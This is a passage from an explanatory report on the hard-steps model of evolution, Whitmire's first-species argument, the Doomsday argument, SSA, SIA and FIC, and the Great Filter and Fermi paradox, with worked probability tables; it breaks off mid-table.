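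Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two candidates, since life and oxygen-producing photosynthesis both began without it. Life could not begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until giant impacts stopped. Heat may have delayed photosynthesis, since modern cyanobacteria cannot grow above about 73°C and some chemical evidence suggests that the early oceans were hotter than 70°C. Many climate modellers think the oceans were between 0 and 40°C, though, in which case something else may have delayed it, such as a shortage of land and fresh water.

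A threshold sets the earliest date at which a step could have happened, but the step need not have followed quickly. Humans appeared about 400 million years after oxygen reached a suitable level, which Mills described as relatively quick in Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025). But Watson counts the step to humans as unlikely in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years.

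The timing of our arrival doesn't settle this disagreement. Suppose the window for humans opened 0.4 Gyr ago and will close in 1 Gyr. If a single hard step happened within that window, it would fall in the first 0.4 Gyr 29% of the time, so our arrival date would be unremarkable. An easier step, with an average wait of 0.4 Gyr, would fit that date only about 1.3 times as well.

### What the delays leave unexplained

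The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is one of the five candidate hard steps. If photosynthesis was a hard step, the windows for complex cells, animals and humans all opened because of a lucky event. Mills and colleagues reply that it may not have been hard, and that once it existed the rise of oxygen was only a matter of time. The Great Oxidation followed either within about 100,000 years or after hundreds of millions of years, depending on when photosynthesis evolved. In some models, the later rises in oxygen also result from the ordinary cycling of elements through rock, air and sea, with no special trigger.

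This is a reasonable case, but nobody knows whether it holds on other planets. Mills and colleagues accept that on some of them, rocks and gases might always use up oxygen faster than living things could produce it. A planet's mass, composition and distance from its star would then work as try-once steps. Mills and colleagues also accept that if oxygen was unlikely to rise in the time available, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

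Watson agrees that the environment caused long delays but thinks that some hard steps remain. He estimates that about 0.5 Gyr passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation, and at least 1 Gyr between the first complex cells and the upheavals that came before large animals. Let T be the length of the habitable window and D the total delay. Because the delay shortens the time available for the n hard steps, the formula for evenly spaced steps becomes:

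average date of the last step = (nT + D) / (n + 1)

With a window of 5.7 Gyr, of which 80% has passed, the best fit is four hard steps if there was no delay, and between two and three if there was a delay of 1.5 Gyr. Watson's preferred steps are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans. He leaves out animals because complex bodies evolved several times, and he doubts that the origin of life was hard. He is less sure about complex cells than about photosynthesis, because complex cells appeared fairly soon after the air had enough oxygen for them.

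By the same formula, even a delay of 3.4 Gyr would allow one hard step. If there were no hard steps, delays would have to account for nearly all of the 4.6 Gyr, which would leave Carter's coincidence unexplained.

Mills and colleagues suggest that the pace of change varies between planets and may have been unusually slow on Earth. That would remove the need for hard steps, but if oxygen usually builds up faster elsewhere, most observers should find themselves on younger planets than ours, which makes our position odd. If oxygen usually builds up more slowly, most planets become uninhabitable before they have enough of it, and observers arise late on the few where it builds up in time. Our late arrival would then be unsurprising, but species like ours would be rare, as Carter concluded.

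Hanson also argues that if none of the steps behind us was hard, something else must explain why we have not detected other civilisations. It could be a try-once condition that few planets meet, or an obstacle that technological species have yet to face. He complains that Mills and colleagues do not discuss which. They would presumably reply that searches have covered too little of the sky for the lack of detections to need explaining. That is a fair reply for civilisations like ours, but less so for ones that spread across galaxies.

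### What other planets' air could show

In *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* (The Space Review), Mills and colleagues accept that hard steps could still exist. The most promising way to find out is to look for oxygen and other gases in the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars.

| Which early steps are hard | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
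| The origin of life | Almost no signs of life |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, but not the origin of life | Perhaps many atmospheres like the early Earth's, but almost none rich in oxygen |
| None, and no later step is hard either | Oxygen-free atmospheres on young living planets, oxygen-rich ones on older planets, and signs of technology on planets that are old enough |

Watson expects to see only atmospheres like the early Earth's. He suggests that finding oxygen or ozone could refute the hard-steps hypothesis, but notes that oxygen can build up without life, for example when a planet loses a lot of hydrogen to space. Oxygen together with methane would be much better evidence of life, because the two gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected both in the Earth's atmosphere.

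Oxygen from living things on even a few planets would show that photosynthesis is not extremely hard to evolve, because our existence does not depend on what happened there. But it would not refute the whole model, because complex cells or technological species could still be extremely rare on planets with plenty of oxygen. To test the final step, astronomers would have to find signs of technology, or search enough old, oxygen-rich planets to be confident that there were none.

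### Clever animals on other branches

Until then, the best evidence about the later steps comes from other animals. Crows and octopuses both use tools. We could have existed even if they weren't clever, so under SSA their abilities are evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. The neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke compared intelligence across species and found no higher human ability without precursors in other animals.

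The last ancestor we shared with octopuses was probably a tiny sea worm with very little intelligence, so octopuses must have evolved nearly all of theirs separately. Our last common ancestor with crows was much more recent and already had a backbone and a brain. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that the more distantly related two species are, the less likely they are to evolve the same solution in similar conditions. If so, octopuses are better evidence than crows that intelligence evolves easily.

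This evidence covers only what happened after the lineages split. Octopuses inherited complex cells, animal bodies and probably nerve cells from ancestors they share with us, and they breathe oxygen from the same source. We could not have evolved without these, so the selection effect still applies to these steps, and octopuses are no evidence that any of them was easy. The same goes for luck that affected the whole planet. If large-brained animals could flourish on land only after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, crows owe their intelligence partly to the same accident as we do.

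No other clever animal has come close to technology. Suppose there are five clever lineages besides ours, and each had the same chance of producing a technological species by now. If that chance was 50%, the probability that all five would fail is only 3%. If it was 10%, the probability is 59%, and if it was one in a million, all five would almost certainly fail. So it seems that clever animals don't usually develop technology, at least not quickly, but we can't infer from five failures whether the step is moderately difficult or almost impossible. Convergence makes it likely that some planets with animals have clever ones, but we can't infer from it whether any of those develop technology.

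### Codes and their readers

Language is an obvious candidate for what the other animals lack. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that the two real bottlenecks were the genetic code and symbolic language. Neither appears as a separate step in Hanson's list or among the five usual candidates. Carter's first suggestions, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain, were closer to this pair.

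Prokopenko and colleagues define an algorithmic bottleneck by three conditions that have to be met together. Symbols must stand for functions, some machinery must read the symbols and act on them, and the symbols must help to specify or maintain the machinery. The genetic code fits this well. Sequences of DNA specify proteins, and some of those proteins belong to the machinery that reads DNA. The code is useless without a reader, but a cell needs the code to build the reader. If C is the code and I is its interpreter, then:

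I = f(C) and C = g(I), so C = g(f(C))

Here f stands for building the interpreter from the code, and g for how the living organism preserves and copies the code. Evolution has to find a pair that keeps reproducing itself. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the balance resembles a saddle. A system exactly on the right line moves towards the balance point, but one slightly to either side slides away, so only a narrow range of paths leads through.

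On their account, human language crossed a similar threshold. Animal signals are mostly about the animal itself and its immediate situation. People can talk about absent or imaginary things, using words with conventional meanings and a grammar that allows phrases inside other phrases. But the parallel with the genetic code is looser here, because genes build a cell's machinery, while a language does not build the brain that interprets it.

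The argument gives a reason why both steps might be hard, but it doesn't estimate how long either should take. Even if few evolutionary paths lead to a step, it may happen quickly given enough opportunities, and a crude code and crude machinery for reading it could perhaps have improved together. The early date of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) is also some evidence against the genetic code being a bottleneck. All known life inherited the code from LUCA, so the code must have evolved within the Earth's first few hundred million years.

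Language is harder to judge. Vermeij considers it such a good idea that it would evolve again, though perhaps at a different time and in a different form, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. Unlike the other unique innovations on his list, language is recent, so the loss of old evidence can't easily explain why we know of only one case. But our species has had language for far too short a time for us to expect another to have evolved it since. The better evidence that language is hard to evolve is that clever animals lived for millions of years before us without, as far as anyone knows, developing it, although they may just have needed longer than we did rather than being stuck.

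## If we are a typical first species, do such species die young?

Humans were the first species on Earth to develop technology. In *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, Whitmire (2017) argued from this that technological species typically die out within a few centuries and wreck their planet's biosphere in the process. According to *The Implications of Cosmic Silence* (Cambridge University Press), Whitmire had earlier thought that other civilisations could be millions or billions of years ahead of us.

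His argument relies on the principle of mediocrity, which says that you should assume you are a typical member of a suitably chosen group unless you have evidence to the contrary. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (Vilenkin, 2011) defends it with a bet. At a meeting, the organisers put a hat on your head that you can't see. Around you, 80% of people wear white hats and 20% wear black ones. If everyone bets that their own hat is white, 80% of them win, but only half would win by tossing a coin.

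Whitmire applies the principle to all technological species that exist now in the universe, and assumes there are at least 100 or so. We are the first such species on Earth, and we have had technology for only about a century. If we are typical, most of the others are also young and the first on their planets.

In Vilenkin's bet, you infer the colour of your own hat from the hats of everyone else at the meeting. Here we have to infer everyone else's case from our own, and a single case is weaker evidence. Suppose you think the share of species that are first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Finding that yours is first then raises the probability that most species are first, from 50% to 75%. Brewer and colleagues get the same figures when Alice, their Welsh reasoner, asks whether Wales has more people than the United States.

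### Room for successors

Whitmire gets a stronger result by asking how many technological species a planet like ours could produce, one after another. Four-limbed animals began living on land about 360 million years ago, and he expects the Earth to stay cool enough for humans for another 1.3 billion years. If a technological species takes 360 million years to evolve from such animals, there is room for about 4.6 of them. Counting instead from the first proto-primates, 60 million years ago, there is room for about 23. So if technological species usually died out and left the biosphere intact, most of them would not be the first on their planet. Whitmire infers that the first one usually damages the biosphere too much for another to evolve.

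By his own reckoning, even if all land life died out with us, there would still be time for several more technological species to evolve. To prevent this, the catastrophe would have to destroy everything that depends on oxygen, which could set evolution back by 2.5 billion years. He suggests that photosynthesis might fail in the oceans and rainforests. But humans would die before the oxygen ran out, so something would have to keep removing it after we were gone. For comparison, the extinction at the end of the Permian period killed about 96% of marine species, and life recovered within 5 to 30 million years.

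Let H be the hypothesis that technological species usually ruin their biosphere when they die out, and N the number of chances a planet has to produce one. Whitmire takes the probability of being first to be 1 if H is true and 1/N if it is false. With a prior of one half for H, Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | we are first) = N / (N + 1)

This is 0.82 for N = 4.6, 0.93 for N = 14 and 0.96 for N = 23.

One half is a high prior for a catastrophe worse than any in the last 500 million years. A prior of 1% would give a posterior of only 4% for N = 4.6 and 19% for N = 23. Whitmire accepts that a very low prior would give a low posterior, but thinks environmental dangers and the lack of any sign of other civilizations might justify a prior above one half.

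The value of N is also questionable. The proto-primates were our own ancestors, and any species will seem to have evolved quickly if the count starts from its recent ancestors. Starting from our split with the other apes, 7 million years ago, would make N 187 and raise the probability of H above 99%. It makes more sense to start when conditions first allowed any technological species to evolve, so 4.6 is the most defensible of Whitmire's figures.

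### The missing hypothesis

Whitmire mentions two other explanations but leaves them out of the calculation. One is that the first species usually survives and keeps others from evolving, which he rejects because of our age. The other is that technological species are so unlikely to evolve that a planet almost never produces two. Nearly all of them would then be the first on their planets, even without a catastrophe.

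He dismisses this second explanation for two reasons. The first is that high intelligence evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes, and that Neanderthals developed large brains in parallel with us. But all of these are primates, so they provide little evidence about how easily intelligence evolves from the first land animals.

His second reason is that if technological species were improbable, we should find ourselves near the end of the period in which land animals can live, but we are in the first 22% of it. This reasoning works if several hard steps had to follow the first land animals. The chance of finishing this early is about 5% with two hard steps and 1% with three. But a single hard step is equally likely to happen at any point in the period, so it would happen this early 22% of the time.

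An original calculation shows how much the omission matters. It assigns equal priors to three hypotheses, with N = 4.6. The second column uses only the fact that we are first, and the third also uses our arrival in the first 22% of the window.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood of being first | Likelihood of being first and this early |
|---|---|---|
| The first species usually ruins the biosphere | 1 | 1 |
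| Such species arise at most once per planet, through one hard step | 1 | 0.22 |
| Several usually arise in succession | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Resulting probability of ruin** | **0.45** | **0.70** |

Being first is therefore equally good evidence for ruin and for rarity, and Whitmire's 0.82 falls to 0.45. Our early date then favours ruin, because under that hypothesis technological species evolve easily. But the figure of 0.70 also depends on easy evolution taking exactly 360 million years every time. If the wait varies randomly around that average, and we compare how well each hypothesis fits our actual date, the probability of ruin is about 0.56. The priors matter at least as much. Using the figures in the last column, someone who initially thought rarity ten times as likely as ruin would still favour rarity by about 2 to 1.

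### What our age adds

Whitmire separately argues that technological species are short-lived. If we are typical, the average age of existing technological species should be close to our own age of 100 years. He assumes that their ages follow a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of about 100 years. After allowing for some older species, he concludes that technological species typically last about 500 years or less. Most of this conclusion follows from the assumed bell curve, because a curve centred on our own age includes almost no old species.

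His looser estimate requires only that our age fall within the middle 95% of ages. If ages are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, that maximum could be as high as 4,000 years, since our age of 100 years is 2.5% of 4,000. If the maximum were a billion years, only one in ten million species would be as young as we are.

But a species will probably ask this question when it is young, soon after acquiring the science needed to ask it. A species that will last a billion years would also ask in its first few centuries of science, and would wrongly conclude that it was about to die out. Whitmire conceded this in 2017. In a follow-up letter with the same title, Whitmire (2018) replied that the objection narrows the reference class to young species, of which we are typical by definition. He prefers to assume that we are also typical of technological species of all ages.

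Whitmire compares us to a student who learns about the principle of mediocrity at college. The student is bound to be about 20, which is still a fairly typical age among people in general. But we know that 20 is typical only because we know how long people live. Whitmire admits that the comparison would fail for infants, whose age is not typical. Whether a technological species 100 years old is more like the student or an infant depends on how long such species last, which is what he is trying to find out.

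He also gives an example in which the principle would have worked. The first radio pulsar discovered had a period of 1.3 seconds, which turned out to be close to the average of about 0.8 seconds. But the first planet astronomers found around a Sun-like star, in 1995, was a giant that orbits its star in about four days. Such planets are rare, but astronomers found one first because they are easy to detect. Our species' youth could mislead us in a similar way if species usually first ask how long they will last when they are young.

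Whitmire allows that the average lifetime could still be long. If 99% of technological species lasted 100 years and 1% lasted a billion, the average would be 10 million years. But if new species arise at a steady rate, the long-lived ones accumulate until they make up about 99.999% of those in existence, and only about one in 100,000 would be as young as we are. To treat us as typical of existing species, as he does, he would have to rule out even the 1% that last a billion years.

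If the argument from age fails, so does his reason for rejecting the hypothesis that first species usually survive and prevent successors. Adding that hypothesis to the table as a fourth, with an equal prior and a likelihood of 1, lowers the probability of ruin from 0.70 to 0.41.

### The Doomsday argument

The argument from age resembles the Doomsday argument, which Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 109 billion have been born so far. Under SSA, with all past and future humans in the reference class, your chance of having your place in the order of births is 1 divided by the total, so your place favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1.

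The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a version of this argument that uses only the current age of what we observe. If we observe something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it, so its total lifetime should be at most 40 times its current age. For a technology 100 years old, the limit is 4,000 years, the same as Whitmire's looser limit.

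*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) parodies Gott's reasoning. If we are at a random point in history, we are probably not very near the middle. We can therefore be 95% confident that the number of people still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion, though it could be zero or many trillions. This is as valid as Gott's interval and gives no reason to expect a short future. The version based on birth order avoids the problem, because the probability of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of people, which makes large populations less likely wherever in history you are. But Lacki argues that the same penalty, applied to observers of every kind, would lead you to conclude that you are the only observer.

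Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, object that we don't know enough about the future to say what a typical time would be. They compare assuming the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score seems typical enough.

### Keeping typicality without doomsday

Whitmire rejects the Doomsday argument too. He argues that you can't be a random selection from all the humans who will ever live. You could not have been Cleopatra, for example. Similarly, the Allies in the Second World War used the serial numbers of captured and destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany had built. They could not have used those numbers to estimate how many Germany would ever build, because they could not capture tanks that did not exist yet. Whitmire thinks the principle of mediocrity still applies to technological species that exist now,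 because they are all available for comparison.

This choice of reference class is consistent, but Whitmire's reason for it also counts against his argument. If you could not have been Cleopatra, you could not have been born to another species in a distant galaxy either. He needs some other reason to exclude people who live at other times while including aliens who live now.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* describes a thought experiment in which excluding future people from the reference class does not avoid the doomsday conclusion. Adam knows that the first human will have billions of descendants unless 20 coins all come up heads, but he does not know that he is the first human. Then a voice tells him that he is. His chance of being first is 10 billion times higher if there are no descendants than if there are 10 billion people in total. This outweighs the odds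 of about a million to one against 20 heads. Unless Adam accepts SIA, he should be about 10,000 to 1 confident that the coins will all come up heads, even if nobody has tossed them yet. He can't exclude future people from his reference class before the voice speaks, because he does not know whether the others live before or after him.

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to treating ourselves as a random selection even from observers alive today. Suppose one theory predicts that far more intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere than on Earth, and another predicts none there. If you treat yourself as a random intelligent being in the Solar System, being human is strong evidence against the first theory, even if no one has looked for life on Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy, because we know that we exist but have no evidence that anything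 selected us at random.

On their view, we should judge a theory only by how probable it makes it that our evidence exists somewhere. A large enough universe will contain young first species whether or not most technological species die young. We would then learn almost nothing about other technological species from Whitmire's two observations.

### Under SIA and full indexical conditioning

SIA exactly cancels the Doomsday argument. If 200 trillion people ever live instead of 200 billion, your existence is 1,000 times as likely, but your particular place in the order of births is 1,000 times less likely.

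SIA also cancels both of Whitmire's arguments. As in the region model, later species don't change how many people are in first species, so Whitmire's 0.82 goes back to 0.5 if first species are equally populous whether or not they ruin their planets. A species goes through its first century only once, however long it lasts afterwards, so being young is no evidence of a short life. SIA does support a different argument that danger lies ahead, based on the fact that we see no other civilizations.

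Full indexical conditioning (FIC) keeps the Doomsday argument. If N is now the total number of humans who will ever live and k is your place in the order of births, Brewer and colleagues give a likelihood of:

1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

They consider this a modest effect, but its size depends on the prior. If every factor of ten in the final total has equal prior probability, there is about a 10% chance that the total will be more than ten times the number born so far, and a 1% chance that it will be more than 100 times. Using the whole genus *Homo* as the reference class gives a somewhat larger total, because more people have already been born. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning drops the 1/N factor, so your birth rank rules out only totals smaller than k.

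Neal objects that the 1/N factor leads to strange conclusions in unusual cases. If a disaster left one woman alive and she knew she was the last human, the same reasoning would give her evidence that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this but point out that she would know far more about the past than we know about the future, so the effect would hardly matter.

FIC is also a problem for Whitmire, because under it the reference class must include everyone the question is about. How long technological species typically last is a question about all such species, including those that have yet to evolve. A class limited to species that exist now is therefore too small, and enlarging it brings back the comparison with future observers that Whitmire rejects.

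### Doom for most civilisations

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, develop a more careful argument for a conclusion like Whitmire's. In their model, a civilisation either dies out early or spreads and ends up with R times as many people. If the universe contains many civilisations, both kinds have equally many people in their early stages. Finding yourself in an early stage therefore does not tell you which kind yours is. But early people make up a larger share of everyone if most civilisations die young. If a fraction f of civilisations survive, the chance that a random person lives in an early stage is:

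1 / [1 + f(R − 1)]

If R is a million and every value of f is equally likely beforehand, our chance of long-term survival falls from 50% to about 7%. The ordinary Doomsday argument would reduce it to one in a million. The chance is lower than 7% if civilisations have to survive several independent threats and, for each threat, every survival rate is equally likely beforehand.

| Number of threats | Chance of survival before counting our early position | Chance afterwards |
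|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

This argument raises the probability only of dangers that most civilisations share, and it does not require anyone to ruin a biosphere. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) use asteroids as an example in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. Our early position is some evidence that planetary systems like ours generally contain many dangerous asteroids, but it is no evidence that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth.

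Gerig and colleagues' result still depends on treating yourself as a random member of all the observers who ever exist, including those in the far future. Accepting SIA would return our estimated chance of survival to what it was before we considered our early position. The three researchers disagree about whether to accept SIA.

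## Does an empty sky put the hard steps behind us or ahead of us?

The Great Filter argument also warns of danger ahead, but it starts from the empty sky instead of from our own youth. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it very improbable that dead matter becomes a civilisation visible across space. In 1998 he listed nine steps along the way, without claiming that the list was complete:

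1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life with many cells
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

Life on Earth has taken the first eight steps. As far as anyone can see, nobody has taken the ninth, so at least one of the nine must be very improbable.

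Suppose N star systems have had time to produce an expanding civilisation that we would have noticed. Let p be the chance that a star system reaches our stage, and e the chance that a species at our stage goes on to expand visibly. The expected number of expanding civilisations is then:

N × p × e

We see no expanding civilizations, so the expected number of them is probably not much above 1. That number is the number of stars, about 10²², times the chance p that a star produces a species like ours, times the chance e that such a species goes on to expand. This means p × e should be no more than about 10⁻²², so the easier the steps behind us were, the worse our prospects of expanding. If p is 10⁻²¹, humanity could still have a 10% chance. But if one star in 100 produces a species like ours, our chance is at most about 10⁻²⁰, the figure Hanson gave in a mailing-list message, *Re: The Great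 Filter* (1996), for a filter that lies entirely ahead.

This assumes that most species able to expand would do so. Hanson argues that a few members of a species are enough to settle new places, and that their descendants will eventually outnumber those who stay home. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) adds that self-copying probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy in about 20 million years, so a single expansionist civilisation would be enough to reach them all.

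A late filter therefore has to work almost without exception. Some astronomers suggest that civilisations either destroy themselves or lose their urge to expand, but Hanson objects that they give no reason why this would happen so reliably. Even if only one world in a million survived its wars and ecological disasters, a factor of 10¹⁶ out of 10²² would still need explaining. Bostrom considers asteroids and supervolcanoes poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A collapse that only delayed a civilisation by a few thousand years would not explain the empty sky either. Bostrom thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys it.

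The explanation for an empty sky could also be harmless. Hanson notes that if travel between the stars is much harder than it looks, we may have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the Solar System.

Hanson guesses that most of the filter is in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he thinks we understand least. He adds two steps to his nine or so hard biological ones: getting the right kind of planet, and avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonisation. If each of the eleven steps cut the odds by a factor of 100, together they would cut them by a factor of 10²². Humanity would then have about a 1% chance of expanding, which is bleak but far better than 10⁻²⁰.

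### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless

Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, its origin would probably be easy, and the filter would have to be at a later step. More complex Martian life would rule out more of the steps in our past as the filter, so he thinks a fossil resembling a vertebrate would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover.

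The observation selection effect does not undermine this reasoning, because we could have existed whether or not Mars ever had life. But Martian life would have to have arisen independently of life on Earth. If rocks had carried microbes from one planet to the other, we would only have found more descendants of a single origin. Mars and Earth also share a star, so we could not learn from Martian fossils how lucky the Solar System was as a whole.

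This report's own rough calculation of how bad the news would be assumes that one of Hanson's nine steps is the entire filter, and that each step is equally likely to be that one.

| Independent find on Mars | Steps it would rule out as the filter | Chance that the filter is ahead of us |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11% |
| Simple cells | 2 and 3 | 14% |
| Complex cells | 2 to 4 | 17% |
| A vertebrate-like animal | 2 to 6 | 25% |
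| Ruins of a technological species | 2 to 8 | 50% |

Bostrom says that a vertebrate-like fossil would make it very probable that most of the filter is ahead. That conclusion depends on already doubting that the filter could be the need for a suitable star system or the evolution of early vertebrates into humans. He argues that the last stage, from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, was too quick to be a strong candidate, but something improbable could still have happened in the several hundred million years of vertebrate evolution before it.

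Finding no life on Mars would be weaker evidence than finding some. Suppose life had a 50% chance of starting there if its origin is easy, and almost no chance if its origin is hard. Finding life would then almost prove that the origin is easy, while finding none would favour a hard origin by only 2 to 1.

Hanson argues by the same reasoning that a radio signal from another civilisation would be bad news about our chances of expanding, and that the nearer its source, the worse the news. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* disputes that evidence for a late filter is bad news, arguing that, given the choice, we should prefer a late filter to an early one.

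### Multiplying best guesses

The case for a Great Filter seems strongest if you start confident that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this confidence comes from misusing the Drake equation. People usually choose a single best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses together, as if they were certain of every one.

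In a simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. You know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. With that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

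If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, and do this many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but much of that comes from a few draws with very large numbers. In half the draws, the expected number is below about 9, and it can easily fall below 1 when several factors are small at once.

Sandberg and colleagues applied this method to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random. The average was 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one.

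Second, they chose their own ranges. For most factors they gave equal probability to every factor of ten within a range, such as 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, and 100 years to 10 billion years for how long a civilisation stays detectable. They treated the origin of life differently. If life starts at a rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable chemicals that lasts for a time t, then the fraction of planets with life is:

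1 − e^(−λVt)

The volume in which life could start, V, might alone vary by 20 orders of magnitude, depending on whether life needed an ocean or a thin film on warm rock. The rate is far less certain. If the right molecular arrangement has to arise by random search, the expected wait grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so modest uncertainty about the size becomes enormous uncertainty about the rate. Sandberg and colleagues therefore used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This gives about a 42% probability that life originates less than once per ten billion planets.

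They then updated the results on different versions of the empty-sky observation. The survey of galaxies in the table looked for waste heat.

| Method or evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Combining published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their ranges, after finding no civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their ranges, after the survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
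| Their ranges, if no interstellar civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches of nearby stars have covered so little that they hardly affect whether we should expect the hard steps to be behind us or ahead of us. The absence of alien settlers is strong evidence on this question only if civilisations would be able and willing to settle the galaxy.

The 38% comes almost entirely from the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues still get 32% when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value. The result therefore depends little on disagreements about astronomy, but heavily on how much weight we give to rates like 10⁻⁴⁰ per planet. Chemistry may have shortcuts that a random search lacks. Sandberg and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice of midpoint was partly arbitrary.

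Life's early start on Earth also counts against extremely low rates. As a rough check, we can treat the lower half of Sandberg and colleagues' curve as a slow origin of life and the upper half as a fast one. If Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a fast origin are right, the 38% falls to about 5%. With odds of 3 to 1, which are closer to what we get if many hard steps followed life's origin, it falls to about 19%. Both figures are still far from negligible, so they don't undermine Sandberg and colleagues' main point that nobody knows enough about the origin of life to be astonished by an empty galaxy.

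### Which factor is the small one

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the small factor is probably behind us, and that an empty sky is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. When they assume that no civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy, the median fraction of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10⁻³⁸, but the median lifetime of a civilisation stays at about a million years.

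An empty sky mostly lowers our estimate of whichever factor we already thought most likely to be tiny. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that technological species are very rare, a 30% chance that they are common and usually expand, and a 10% chance that they are common but nearly always die out before expanding. An empty sky rules out the second possibility. The probability that they are very rare then rises from 60% to 86%, while the probability that they are common but nearly always die out rises only from 10% to 14%.

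However, Sandberg and colleagues' ranges partly build in this conclusion. They assume that at least one in 100 intelligent species becomes detectable, which rules out a strong late filter at that step. They acknowledge that the answer could change if that fraction were radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the past steps shrank below about seven orders of magnitude. Their method also gives no extra weight to hypotheses with more observers, so anyone who accepts SIA will reach a very different conclusion.

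### Grace's case for a late filter

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) argued that if we accept SIA, we should expect much of the filter to be ahead of us. A comparison of two worlds shows why. In the early-filter world, one suitable planet in a million produces a species at our stage, and every such species expands. In the late-filter world, every suitable planet produces a species at our stage, but only one such species in a million expands.

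Both worlds have one expanding civilisation per million planets, so they look equally empty to a species that can't detect others like itself. But the late-filter world has a million times as many people in our position, so SIA favours it by a million to one. If its initial probability was 1%, it rises to about 99.99%, and the estimated chance that humanity will expand falls from 99% to about 1 in 10,000.

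Grace points out that the prior could be far lower than 1%. Someone might think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter is ahead, and otherwise expect the steps ahead to cut the odds by no more than a factor of ten. With a total filter of 10²², the first hypothesis implies at least 10¹⁰ times as many species at our stage as the second, so under SIA they would still favour the first by about 10 to 1. Fossils on Mars would hardly change their mind, because they would already have concluded that the early steps were easy.

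SIA supports this argument even though it cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument. In *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*, Grace explains that the hypotheses in this argument differ in how many people could be you, while those in the ordinary version differ only in how many people come after you.

*Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* objected that we know we are on Earth, with its particular history and chemistry. On this view, nobody on another nearby planet could have our exact experiences, so the number of other species should not matter. The essay's author later withdrew the objection. Suppose Earth is one of four planets, and that only one of them has life if the filter is early, while all four do if it is late. If life on Earth would always produce you, your chance of existing is 1/4 with an early filter and 1 with a late one. Knowing which planet you are on does not remove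 that difference.

Neal's full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) leads to a similar conclusion. His formula penalises easy evolution only if other species are likely to interfere with us, so FNC favours worlds where intelligent species evolve easily but rarely expand.

### What SSA implies

Under SSA, the answer depends on who is in the reference class. If it includes only people in species at our stage, everyone in it sees what we see in both worlds, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1%.

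Suppose we also count the people in expanding civilisations, each of which eventually has a million times as many people as a species at our stage. In the early-filter world, only about one person in a million lives at our stage. In the late-filter world, a million species at our stage together have as many people as the one expanding civilisation, so half of all people live at our stage. Being at our stage therefore favours the late filter by about 500,000 to 1. This is the Doomsday argument applied to species instead of births.

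Extending the class backwards to include clever animals, while leaving out later civilisations, can have the same effect. Suppose every suitable planet has as many clever animals as a technological species has people. Members of species at our stage are again one in a million of the class in the early-filter world and half of it in the late-filter world. This works only if the early filter comes after clever animals evolve. If that filter were the origin of life, the lifeless planets would have no animals to include.

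| Rule and reference class | Odds, late filter to early | Probability of a late filter, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, species at our stage only | 1 : 1 | 1% |
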